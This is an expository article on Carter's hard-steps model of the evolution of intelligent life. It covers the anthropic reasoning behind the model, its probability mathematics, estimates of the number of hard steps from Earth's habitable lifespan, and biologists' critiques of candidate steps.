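# Carter's hard-steps model of the evolution of intelligent life

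## The coincidence Carter noticed and the argument he drew from it

The hard-steps model is a probabilistic account of how intelligent life evolves on a planet. It supposes that the path from lifeless chemistry to beings capable of science includes at least one event so improbable that, on most suitable planets, it does not happen in the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983 after noticing that humans appeared on Earth roughly halfway through the Sun's life. From this he concluded that intelligent life is rare, even on planets as favourable as ours. The model still influences debates about life beyond Earth, although Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, complain that astrophysicists, economists and futurists have done most of the work on it and that very few evolutionary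 biologists have replied.

In Carter's model, a step is "hard" when its average waiting time is longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, uses the example of throwing two sixes in a row with an ordinary die, which takes 42 throws on average. This is hard for a player with only a dozen throws, who will probably fail, but not for one with several hundred, who will almost certainly succeed.

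### From cosmology to biology

Carter worked mainly on black holes. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, traces his interest in coincidences to a textbook he read as a student, Hermann Bondi's *Cosmology*, which discussed a puzzle due to Paul Dirac. In 1937 Dirac had pointed out that the age of the universe is about 10³⁹ times the time light takes to cross an electron. The electrical force between a proton and an electron is stronger than the gravitational force between them by about the same factor. Since the universe keeps getting older, Dirac inferred that gravity must be weakening so that the two numbers stay about equal.

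Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, had a less drastic explanation. Physicists are made of carbon and other elements that stars produce, so some stars must have burned out before any physicist could exist, while others must still be shining to keep a planet warm. Observers therefore exist when the universe's age is close to the lifetime of a typical star. That lifetime depends on the strength of gravity in a way that produces Dirac's match without requiring gravity to change.

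Carter made a general rule out of this reply. He presented it in 1973 at a symposium in Cracow for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth, and published it the next year as *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*. Copernicus had taught astronomers not to assume that humans occupy the centre of things. Carter accepted the lesson but objected to what he saw as its inflation into a dogma, on which the human situation cannot be special in any respect. Observers need particular temperatures and particular chemistry, and they will only ever find themselves where and when those exist. His weak anthropic principle is the instruction to allow for this whenever one reasons from what one sees. (He also proposed a "strong" principle, about the constants of the universe itself. The argument about evolution makes no use of it.)

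*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) came out of a Royal Society discussion meeting on the constants of nature, which the astronomer William McCrea organised, as Ellis (2011) recounts in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*. Carter, who had earlier told cosmologists to remember the biological conditions under which they gather evidence, now told biologists to consider the astrophysical limits within which evolution took place. According to Ellis, he came to regard the result as the most important application of his principle. Carter is the paper's only author, but some catalogues, including PhilArchive, list it under Carter and McCrea, apparently because the journal printed a short discussion after the article, in which McCrea asked a question.

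### The mousetrap

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because a place can be observed from within only if observers exist there. Carter introduces the idea with an example unrelated to life in the universe. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and mice and rats initially seem equally plausible explanations. The investigator sets a trap, and the first animal caught is a mouse.

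The usual rule for weighing such evidence is Bayes's theorem, which in this setting reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if mice are to blame ÷ chance of the evidence if rats are to blame)

If the trap was an ordinary mousetrap, too small for a rat, the first animal caught was going to be a mouse on either theory, unless mice were very scarce. The probability of catching a mouse is then close to 1 on both theories, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1, and the catch barely changes the odds. A pure theoretician who ignored the trap's size would reason that a mouse was a likely catch on the first theory and an unlikely one on the second, and would conclude that mice were to blame.

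The same reasoning applies to life on Earth. Its existence does not favour the hypothesis that life commonly develops on habitable planets over the hypothesis that it almost never does. However rare life may be, the first planet that living investigators examine is bound to be their own, which must have life on it. The biologist Francis Crick had already described the inference from life on Earth to life being common as a "statistical fallacy" in 1981. Finding life on a second habitable planet, picked at random, would favour the hypothesis that life is common, because the investigators' own existence did not guarantee the find.

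So the fact that humans exist cannot show how probable their evolution was. Carter's new idea was that the date they appeared might be more informative, since observers could appear on a habitable planet at a wide range of dates.

### Two timescales and three possibilities

Carter compared two numbers. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years (4 Gyr) to produce humans, a figure he took to be good to within a few tens of per cent; this is the elapsed time, tₑ. The Sun's whole period of steady hydrogen burning, which he took as the limit on how long Earth could support life, is about 10 Gyr. This is the habitable window, T. The two agree to within a factor of about two or so. (Estimates that Mills and colleagues collect now put the end of the biosphere, or at least of land plants, only one to two billion years away, where Carter assumed about five. That matters a good deal for the number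 of hard steps, and much less for the argument here.)

Carter argued that the agreement is odd because the two durations have nothing directly to do with each other. Evolution is slow because living systems are enormously complex, whereas the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

Carter then introduced a third quantity, the intrinsic time t̄, which is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if the window never closed. Nobody has measured t̄, and biologists could not calculate it in 1983 any more than they can now. Even a very short value was conceivable. Carter estimated that strong natural selection could have reached the present outcome tens of thousands of times faster if it had pushed steadily towards it. Selection instead follows whatever advantage the local environment offers at the moment, and nobody knew how much delay this adds on an average planet.

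That leaves t̄ free to be far shorter than T, about equal to it, or far longer.

If the intrinsic time for intelligent life to evolve is far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, observers should appear early in their planet's history, and humans should see a young Sun. But the Sun is not young, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for so great a delay. Mills and colleagues think the slow development of an environment that complex life could tolerate can explain it. Without a reason of that kind, a short intrinsic time is hard to reconcile with how late humans appeared.

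If t̄ is about equal to T, an arrival partway through the window is unsurprising. But two unrelated processes, one governed by genetics and ecology and the other by nuclear burning and gravity, would then have nearly the same characteristic duration by coincidence. Carter set this possibility aside in advance and would take it seriously only if good evidence turned up against the other two.

If t̄ is far longer than T, most habitable planets never produce observers, because their stars die first. Under the weak anthropic principle, the arrival of humans after 4 Gyr, far sooner than average, is consistent with this, because every observer must live on one of the exceptional planets where evolution ran fast enough. Arriving within T already takes great luck, and arriving within a hundredth of T would take much more, which there is no reason to expect. The typical observer should therefore find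 that a sizeable fraction of T has passed, as humans do. Carter preferred this explanation, which implies that civilisations like ours are rare.

After the talk, McCrea said it seemed to him almost as though evolution had to anticipate a catastrophe, and asked what would happen if none came. Carter replied that he would rather speak of a "cut-off", and that a future cut-off played no part in bringing humans about. It matters because it excludes observers who would otherwise have arisen later. In an imaginary universe where stars never failed, the early history of Earth could be exactly the same, and a few civilisations would still arise as early as ours. Many more would follow, until advanced life was far more common in each galaxy than it is now. Observers who arose as early as humans did would then be unusual, whereas with the cut-off they are ordinary.

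### A check with one random step

The reasoning can be tried out on the simplest possible case, in which intelligent life depends on a single random step with the same small chance of happening in every year. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that the step has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/t̄). Take "partway through the window" to mean anywhere between 0.3T and 0.6T, a generous band around Earth's value on Carter's figures. Among planets where the step happens before the window closes, the share on which it falls in that band is

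(e^(−0.3T/t̄) − e^(−0.6T/t̄)) ÷ (1 − e^(−T/t̄)).

| Average waiting time t̄ | Chance the step happens within T | Chance it falls between 0.3T and 0.6T, given that it happens within T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01T | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1T | almost 1 | 0.05 |
| T | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 100T | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If the intrinsic time were a hundredth of the window, observers would have had to take at least thirty times the average time to appear, and the odds against that are about ten trillion to one. If it were a tenth of the window, the chance of their appearing so late would be one in twenty, which is awkward but hardly decisive. The date alone therefore rules out a "far shorter" intrinsic time only if "far shorter" means shorter by well over a factor of ten.

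The last two rows give the same answer because, when the average wait is much longer than the window, the step is about equally likely to happen at any moment within the window. A band covering three tenths of the window then contains three tenths of the successes, whether t̄ is a hundred times T or ten billion times T.

Someone who forgot the selection effect would multiply the two columns together to get the chance that a random planet produces observers in the right band. That chance is 0.19 if t̄ equals T and 0.003 if t̄ is 100T, so the date would appear to favour equal timescales by 64 to 1. Conditioning on the existence of observers, as Carter's principle requires, removes this advantage entirely without creating one for the longer timescale. Only the prior odds can then separate the two hypotheses.

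### The prior

Carter defended those odds by arguing that nobody knew enough about evolution to predict t̄ even roughly, so it could lie anywhere across a huge range, of which values close to T occupy only a small part. A long intrinsic time explains the date without requiring a match, so he saw no need to suppose that two unrelated quantities "just happen to coincide". He conceded that the argument was probabilistic and could not be conclusive, but he called it "rather strong evidence".

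Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, think Carter had no right to dismiss the possibility of coincidence. They point out that unrelated quantities often have similar values, citing a joke by the cosmologist James Peebles, who noticed that his own body gives off about as much power per kilogram as the brightest stable stars. The example is a good one but proves less than they want. Some matches are bound to occur among thousands of pairs of quantities, but that doesn't make a match likely for one particular pair, such as t̄ and T.

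Their other question is harder to answer. How many orders of magnitude does "about equal" cover, and does anything outside biology prevent t̄ from taking every value from zero to infinity? A rough calculation with the one-step model shows how much hangs on this. Give each power of ten the same prior weight, and count t̄ as about equal to T if it lies within a factor of roughly three either way. If the range runs up to ten billion times T, then after taking account of the date the probability of near-equality is about 9 per cent, and a much longer intrinsic time takes nearly all the rest. If the range stops at 100T, near-equality rises to more than a third, and the longer times keep little more than half. (The lower end of the range hardly matters, since the date eliminates most of it.)

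Carter's conclusion is strong if one thinks t̄ could easily have been astronomically large, and fairly weak otherwise. He allowed enormous values because nobody had any quantitative understanding of the rates involved, which made such values "by no means implausible". He described this ignorance fairly, but knowing when humans arrived does not reduce it.

The prior also depends on the two timescales being independent. If some process made evolution run slower around longer-lived stars, t̄ and T would tend to match without any coincidence. Ćirković and colleagues report one such proposal from the astrophysicist Mario Livio. Life on land may need an ozone layer, and the time that layer takes to form may depend on the star's ultraviolet output. Both that output and the star's lifetime vary with its mass.

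## The mathematics of hard steps and the estimate of their number

A single hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the habitable window, but a chain of several tends to finish late, and longer chains tend to finish later. In 1983, Carter used this to estimate n, the number of hard steps, from the date when humans appeared. The estimate also depends on the date when the window ends, which climate modellers have since revised several times.

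### Why a chain of hard steps finishes late

Carter gave each hard step a rate λ per unit of time, so that its average waiting time is 1/λ and, as in the one-step case, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If there are n such steps, all independent and all with the same rate, the chance that every one of them has happened by time t is

p = (1 − e^(−λt))ⁿ.

Easy steps do not appear in the formula because a planet almost always completes them in the time available. Carter gives the eye as an example, since even a crude light detector is useful to an animal almost anywhere.

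For a hard step, λt stays small throughout the window, so 1 − e^(−λt) is very nearly λt. (If λt is 0.01, the exact value is 0.00995.) The chance of finishing the chain by time t is therefore close to (λt)ⁿ, which grows as the nth power of time. Halving the time available cuts the chance to 1/4 if there are two hard steps, and to 1/32 if there are five.

Observers live only on planets where the chain finished before the window closed at T. Dividing the chance of finishing by t by the chance of finishing by T gives the distribution of dates on those planets, and the unknown rate cancels:

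chance of finishing by t, given success by T = (t/T)ⁿ.

The corresponding probability density is n·tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ, and the average completion time is

∫₀ᵀ t · (n·tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ) dt = nT/(n + 1).

A single hard step therefore happens on average halfway through the window. Two are complete on average after two thirds of it, and five after five sixths. The time left over averages T/(n + 1), which Carter approximated as T/n.

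Carter assumed that the steps were equally hard and could happen in any order, but he pointed out that the power law needs neither assumption. With unequal rates, the product λ₁λ₂…λₙ replaces λⁿ and cancels in the same way. A fixed order divides the chance of success by n!, which also cancels. Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that the same model had already appeared in 1953 as an account of how cancers arise, and that it is now standard in that field.

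### Where the earlier steps fall

When a chain of hard steps finishes late, only the last step comes late, and the others are spread out over the whole window.

To see why, suppose that each step can begin only when the one before it is complete, and let the steps happen at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. Each wait follows an exponential distribution, so the joint density of the times is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂ − t₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ − tₙ₋₁)).

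On a successful planet each of these waits is shorter than T, and λT is small for a hard step, so every exponential factor is close to 1. The probability density is therefore approximately the product λ₁λ₂…λₙ. This product does not depend on the times, so any set of dates in the right order is about as probable as any other. The dates are distributed approximately like n points chosen independently and uniformly at random between 0 and T, then numbered in order.

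The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces. Nothing favours one piece over another, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1), and step r falls on average at rT/(n + 1). The remaining time after the last step is simply one more piece. For step r to fall at time t, r − 1 darts must land before t and n − r after it, which gives step r the density

n! ÷ ((r − 1)! (n − r)!) × tʳ⁻¹(T − t)ⁿ⁻ʳ ÷ Tⁿ.

(The preprint of Carter's 2007 paper has t − T in place of T − t, a slip that would make some of the probabilities negative. Lingam and Loeb, in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018), print the correct version.)

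Carter's 1983 paper includes the result that the last step tends to come late, but not that the steps tend to be evenly spaced. The economist Robin Hanson noticed the even spacing in 1998. In a later blog post, *New Hard Steps Results*, he calls it non-intuitive because it holds however much the steps differ in difficulty. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson and Carter then used the distributions of the individual steps to compare the model with Earth's history.

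If a planet has a window of 5 Gyr and two hard steps with average waiting times of 100 Gyr and 1,000 Gyr, the chance of completing both is (5/100) × (5/1,000) ÷ 2, or about one in 8,000. On the planets that succeed, the first step happens on average after 1.67 Gyr and the second after 3.33 Gyr, which leaves 1.67 Gyr of the window. On these planets the second step takes no longer on average than the first, although it is ten times harder, because no observers evolved on planets where it took close to its average waiting time. The length of a gap in a planet's history therefore does not show how hard the step at the end of it was, provided that the step's average waiting time is much longer than the window.

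These are averages, and the scatter around them is wide. In the same example, the standard deviation of each date is about 1.2 Gyr. On one successful planet in ten, the first step falls either within the first 0.13 Gyr or after 3.9 Gyr. On nearly one in five, the two steps come within 0.5 Gyr of each other. Only one in ten has three intervals (before, between and after the steps) that all agree to within a factor of two. Earth's history is a single sample, so it can't be expected to look evenly spaced. Carter thought the scatter so large that refinements such as time-varying rates would hardly be worthwhile.

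The even spacing holds under some changes to the model. According to Hanson's post, the Berkeley statistician David Aldous extended the result to evolution along a branching tree of possible paths, where several processes compete at each fork. But the gaps become shorter if catastrophes can undo a step after it has happened, as in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022). The planets that succeed then tend to be those where the next step followed quickly, before a catastrophe could strike.

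*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* also allows for "try-once" steps, at which a planet gets a single chance. A try-once step with a one-in-a-million chance of success makes observers a million times rarer but does not affect when they appear, so it adds nothing to n and cannot be inferred from dates. A single development whose chance of completion grows as the square of time adds two to n. Dates can constrain n, the exponent in the power law, but it equals the number of improbable events only if all of them are of Carter's kind.

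### One or two steps, and the ladder of progress

Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.5 Gyr old, or about 0.45T with Carter's window of T = 10 Gyr. The chance of completing all the hard steps that early is 0.45 with one step, 0.20 with two, 0.09 with three and 0.02 with five. Carter concluded that there had been one or two hard steps, and that higher numbers quickly became harder to reconcile with the long future Earth seemed to have.

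The result surprised Carter, who had expected a very large number because more "advanced" kinds of animal seem to appear in the fossil record at fairly regular intervals. One of his examples was the placenta. He thought its evolution must be fairly improbable, since it happened on only one side of the Wallace Line, the boundary between the animals of Asia and those of Australia. Steps of that sort every hundred million years or so would imply several tens of hard steps, and a chain that long should finish within the last few per cent of the window.

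Carter saw two ways out of the dilemma. One was that n is large and the window is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime. Ice ages show that the climate depends on poorly understood factors, so perhaps some unforeseen overheating or cooling was going to end Earth's favourable period soon. Carter regarded this as ad hoc. The other, which he preferred, was to accept that n is small and that many of the famous developments in our ancestry were improbable but unnecessary, because evolution could have reached civilisation by other routes. He saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have done it. He suggested that a species with wings would consider wings essential to higher development, just as people tend to do with their own features.

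The year before Carter's paper, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield forecast that most plants would run out of carbon dioxide in only 100 million years. Carter did not cite their paper. If he had used their figure for the time remaining, he would have obtained the several tens of steps that the evolution of intelligence seemed to require.

### How long the biosphere has left

The quickest way to estimate n is to assume that humans arrived exactly on the average schedule. Setting tₑ equal to nT/(n + 1) and rearranging gives

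n = tₑ ÷ (T − tₑ),

the elapsed time divided by the time remaining. The elapsed time is fairly well known. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, take it as 4.4 Gyr, since liquid water first flowed on the surface. Lovelock and Whitfield's forecast then gives 44 steps. Most of the disagreement about n comes from the remaining time.

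Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen, because the Sun is slowly brightening. Carbon dioxide dissolved in rain reacts with silicate rocks, and the products end up as carbonate on the sea floor. This weathering speeds up in a warmer climate, so a brighter Sun should lead to less carbon dioxide in the air. That slows the warming but could eventually starve plants. Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that plants need at least 150 parts per million. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out that C₄ plants, such as maize and sugar cane, can survive on about 10 parts per million because they concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves. This moved the estimated end of plant life to about 0.9 Gyr from now, and most models over the next thirty years gave dates between 0.5 and 1.3 Gyr from now.

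With about 1 Gyr left, the ratio comes to four or five. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life and intelligence*, put n below ten, with a best guess of four. Carter revised his own estimate in 2007. He now assumed a window of about 6 Gyr, five sixths of it already gone, and thought any number from four to eight would fit reasonably well. After adding fossil evidence, he settled on five, or six if life began on Mars, but he considered two more likely if at least 2 Gyr remained. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) compares the dates of the steps with Watson's versions of the model and finds that seven steps fit poorly and a smaller number fits best.

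Graham and colleagues have since estimated a longer future for plants, for three reasons. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier modellers assumed. C₄ plants in their model survive at carbon dioxide levels down to 2.9 parts per million and at temperatures up to 65 °C, rather than the usual limit of 50 °C. The most heat-tolerant plant known, a grass from hot ground, withstands 65 °C when it hosts a particular fungus that is itself infected with a virus. Finally, plant roots speed up weathering by keeping the soil rich in carbon dioxide, so as plants decline, weathering slows, and the fall in carbon dioxide can stop or even reverse for a time. With these changes, plants last for another 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr and die from heat rather than from lack of carbon dioxide. At the upper end of that range the ratio drops to 2.4, so Graham and colleagues suggest two or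 three hard steps.

Two follow-up studies mostly support the longer forecast. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added seafloor weathering, which shortens the forecast by about 0.3 Gyr if it responds strongly to temperature. They still find a lifespan of 1.86 Gyr plausible and one of more than 1 Gyr very likely. Volcanoes are a bigger concern, because when Zhu and colleagues let volcanic output vary at random by as much as it has over the past billion years, they conclude only that plants have a better than even chance of surviving for more than 1 Gyr.

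Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, replaced the simple climate models behind nearly all of these forecasts with a three-dimensional one and found that the simple models tend to exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun. They ran two extreme cases. If weathering hardly responds to temperature, plants overheat after 1.68 or 1.87 Gyr, depending on whether they can stand 50 °C or 65 °C. If weathering responds so strongly that the temperature never changes, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million after 1.35 Gyr and to 1 part per million, which some plants might survive, after 1.84 Gyr. These are maximum lifetimes, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that a runaway greenhouse begins after only 1.1 Gyr in another three-dimensional model. *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) still lists the duration of photosynthetic life on an Earth-like planet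 as an open question. Dividing 4.4 Gyr by 1.1 and by 1.86 gives a range for n of about 2.4 to 4.

All these figures are based on time measured from when Earth first had water, or from when life began. Large animals need far more oxygen than the air contained until roughly the last billion years, and in 1990 Mario Livio and a colleague proposed counting only from then. Carter noted that this would leave about 1 Gyr behind us and 1 Gyr ahead, returning the estimate to his original one or two hard steps. He did not favour this approach because living things produced the oxygen, and he thought its rise was better treated as a result of one of the steps.

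### How weakly one date fixes the number

The ratio gives the value of n for which humans appeared exactly at the expected time. Measuring how much worse other values fit requires the density of completion times at the moment humans appeared. If f is the fraction of the window that had passed by then, the density is n·fⁿ⁻¹, and a higher density means a better fit.

| Number of hard steps | f = 0.45 (10 Gyr window) | f = 0.81 (about 1 Gyr left) | f = 0.70 (about 1.86 Gyr left) |
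|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 2.15 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 30 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.07 | 0.001 |

With 1 Gyr left, five steps fit best, but only about twice as well as one step. One step and twelve steps fit almost equally well. If every number from one to twelve is equally probable at the start, four, five and six steps have a combined probability of 25 per cent. Taking account of the date raises this to 31 per cent. This is a small change, so the long argument over whether n is four, five or six seems to have little point unless other dates from Earth's history can help.

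Simpson reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016). The paper compares a one-step model with one in which n can take any value, assuming that intelligent life arrived 80 per cent of the way through the habitable window. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that fit closely and have few adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better, and the one-step model scored 5.66 against 6.23 for the model with n free. This difference is very weak evidence for a single step, but it shows that the arrival date gives no reason to assume more than one.

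The date is much stronger evidence against large numbers of steps. Thirty steps fit it about thirty times worse than five even if only 1 Gyr remains, and more than a thousand times worse if 1.86 Gyr remains. A shorter window therefore reduces Carter's dilemma but does not remove it, because it allows perhaps a dozen hard steps but does not easily allow the several tens he read into the fossil record.

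The reasoning so far assumes that n is the same for every Earth-like planet. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) considers the case where the waiting times of the steps vary at random between planets. Some planets would then have unusually few hard steps by chance, and nearly all observers would live on those planets, because each extra hard step steeply reduces the chance that observers evolve. Observers should then expect to find a small n in their own past, even if most Earth-like planets faced many more hard steps.

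## Which events could be hard steps, and whether they were improbable

The date when humans appeared barely constrains the number of hard steps. The dates of earlier events could narrow the range, but only if researchers can tell which of those events were hard steps. A hard step must be both improbable and necessary for intelligent life to evolve. Carter thought that the eye evolved too easily to qualify, and that the placenta and wings were unnecessary.

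Nobody can directly measure how improbable an event was billions of years ago, so researchers look for indirect signs. According to Mills and colleagues, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 that a hard step must have happened only once. After a hard step, the planet has far less time left than the step takes on average, so a repeat is unlikely. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, which rules them out as a hard step. A single known occurrence is weaker evidence that a step was hard, because other lineages with the same trait may have died out. Barrow and Tipler therefore added that the trait should depend on many genes, since a lineage that lost such a trait would probably still carry traces of it. Hanson and Watson later required hard steps to be roughly evenly spaced as well.

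Mills and colleagues surveyed the published lists and identified the five most commonly proposed hard steps. The dates below combine their figures with Carter's and those in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021).

| Candidate | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | before 3.5 Gyr ago, perhaps before 4.1 |
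| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | before 2.2 Gyr ago, perhaps by 3.5 |
| Complex cells, with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | by 1.8 Gyr ago, perhaps by 2.5 |
| Animals | about 0.6 Gyr ago |
| Humans | about 200,000 years ago |

Some of the five events may not even have been unique. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, and at least four lineages besides animals have bodies of comparable complexity. Animals count as unique only if they are defined by a narrower feature, such as having cells that can swallow other cells.

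Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, list only two candidates, the genetic code and symbolic language, much the same pair that Carter suggested in 1983. They chose these because a code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code itself specifies that machinery, so the two had to develop together. This is a reason to suspect that the step was difficult, but it gives no estimate of how long it should take.

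### The spacing test

The five leading candidates for hard steps are 0.84 billion years apart on average. The shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion, depending on the dates used. Mills and colleagues, who reject the hard-steps model, concede that this fairly even spacing makes the model more plausible.

The even spacing of the favoured candidates supports the model less than it seems to. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, and the gaps in a single history should usually be uneven. If five dates fall at random, the longest of the four gaps between them is at most three times the shortest only one time in ten. The favoured candidates are therefore more evenly spaced than hard steps would usually be. This could be luck, or researchers may have chosen the events partly for their spacing.

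Carter used the dates to choose the number of hard steps in his 2007 list of six. Geologists divide Earth's history into four eons, two of them about twice as long as the others. Carter thought one step per eon would be too uneven for the model, so he gave each long eon two. His list adds sexual reproduction, about 1.2 Gyr ago, and its gaps range from 0.6 to 1.3 Gyr. These gaps depend on dating complex cells to 2.5 Gyr ago. With the safer date of 1.8 Gyr ago, the gap before them grows to 1.7 Gyr and the gap after them shrinks to 0.6 Gyr. A fair test would need a list drawn up on biological grounds before anyone looked at the dates.

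### Why early life is weak evidence that life starts easily

Oceans formed about 4.4 Gyr ago, and on most accounts life was present by 3.7 Gyr ago at the latest. This early start does not by itself show that life starts readily on any similar planet, because if the rest of evolution is slow, observers can evolve only on planets where life starts early. Kipping (2025) gives an example in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. Suppose evolution always needs 3.7 Gyr to get from the first life to scientists, and Earth's biosphere has 0.9 Gyr left. Life then had to begin by 2.8 Gyr ago for scientists ever to appear on Earth.

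Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that estimates of how easily life begins depended mainly on the choice of prior. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to reduce this dependence by comparing two extreme hypotheses, one in which life starts almost at once and one in which its average waiting time is far longer than the habitable window. Kipping treated everything between the first life and intelligence as one further random step with an unknown rate.

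If both steps are hard, the chance that the first happens within a short time t of the start is about 2t/T. If life starts almost at once, that chance is close to 1. The odds in favour of a fast start are therefore about T/(2t), which Kipping shows is a minimum whatever the rate of the second step, provided t is small enough. In 2020 the odds came to 2.8 to 1 with the oldest undisputed microfossils and 8.7 to 1 with disputed carbon traces from 4.1 Gyr ago.

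A later study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Using that date, Kipping (2025) calculates odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for "strong evidence". The odds stay above 11 to 1 however much longer the biosphere lasts. Kipping cautions that the new date may be wrong, and that life could start quickly under Earth-like conditions and still be rare if such conditions are rare.

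The result also depends on treating all later evolution as one step. If four hard steps had to follow the origin of life, as proponents of five steps believe, life would tend to start earlier even if its origin was just as hard. The same comparison then gives odds of only about 5.6 to 1 in favour of an easy origin.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) compared the formulas in this literature and found them compatible, though they differ in which facts they treat as new evidence and which as background. As the assumed rate of life's origin falls, the fit to life's early appearance worsens, then levels off, and drops to nothing only at rates so low that observers would probably not exist anywhere. If life took 0.5 Gyr to appear in a 10 Gyr window, the best-fitting rate fits that date about seven times better than an extremely low rate does. That difference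 would give little reason to change their mind to someone who already had good grounds for thinking the origin of life was a one-in-a-trillion event.

Older fossils might not help much in estimating the rate at which life arises. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, show that once the earliest known date for life is early compared with the fastest rate one considers possible, pushing it back further adds almost no information about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that traces of life from within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would rule out an extremely rare origin, but the geological record is far too imprecise to establish that timing.

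### Unique events that need not be improbable

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that a probable event can still look unique, and they describe three ways this could happen.

Other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that apparently unique innovations tend to be much older than repeated ones, as one would expect if time erases the evidence of repeats. He also found that, among more recent innovations that had evolved several times, between half and three quarters of the groups that acquired one independently and left fossils contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish.

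The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how extinction could make a repeated event look unique. The ancestors of plants acquired the photosynthetic structures in their cells by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly think that what happened in the ancestors of plants was unique.

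The first lineage to take a step may also have prevented others from taking it. Once oxygen-producing bacteria had spread, a newcomer with a half-developed version of the same chemistry would have had to compete with bacteria that already did it well. Something similar may have happened with the use of light for energy, which evolved at least twice, in two chemically different forms. Each form works best in conditions where the other works poorly, so both survived, and together they may have kept a third from becoming established.

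The third possibility is that a step destroyed the conditions it needed. Life probably began in air without oxygen. Its descendants then added oxygen to the air, so life could hardly begin the same way again.

These explanations seriously weaken the inference from uniqueness to improbability, but they don't show that any of the five steps was probable. Showing that would require positive evidence, such as a plausible chemical route or a second occurrence. The ancestor of complex cells somehow took in the bacterium that became its power source, yet swallowing another cell requires elaborate machinery that only complex cells seem to have. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to this puzzle and predict that such puzzles will turn out to involve very rare accidents. They accept that finding an easy route would count against their view.

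### Oxygen and the opening of windows

Carter knew of no reason for a long delay before observers appeared, but Mills and colleagues also argue that for most of Earth's history the environment would have killed any observers. The clearest example is the near absence of oxygen from the air until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

| Event | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air reached that level |
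|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | by about 2.2 Gyr ago |
| Animals | about 0.1% to 1%, disputed | disputed; perhaps long before animals appeared |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | lastingly, about 0.4 Gyr ago |
| Open fires | at least 87.8% | about the same time |

The estimate of how much oxygen humans need comes from the highest permanent settlements, where the air is thinnest. By these estimates, people could have lived on Earth long term only during about the last 9 per cent of its history. Oxygen can't explain the dates of the first two candidates, because both began without it. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for photosynthesis, though many climate models simulate mild oceans.

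A threshold explains why an event did not happen earlier, but not how long it took once it could happen. Humans appeared about 0.4 Gyr after the air had enough oxygen. If plants survive for another 1 to 1.86 Gyr, that is between 18 and 29 per cent of the way through the period with suitable air. This is not late, and it fits either a fairly quick process or a single hard step, which could fall anywhere in the period. Oxygen therefore removes much of the need for several hard steps in the last stretch, but it does not rule out earlier ones.

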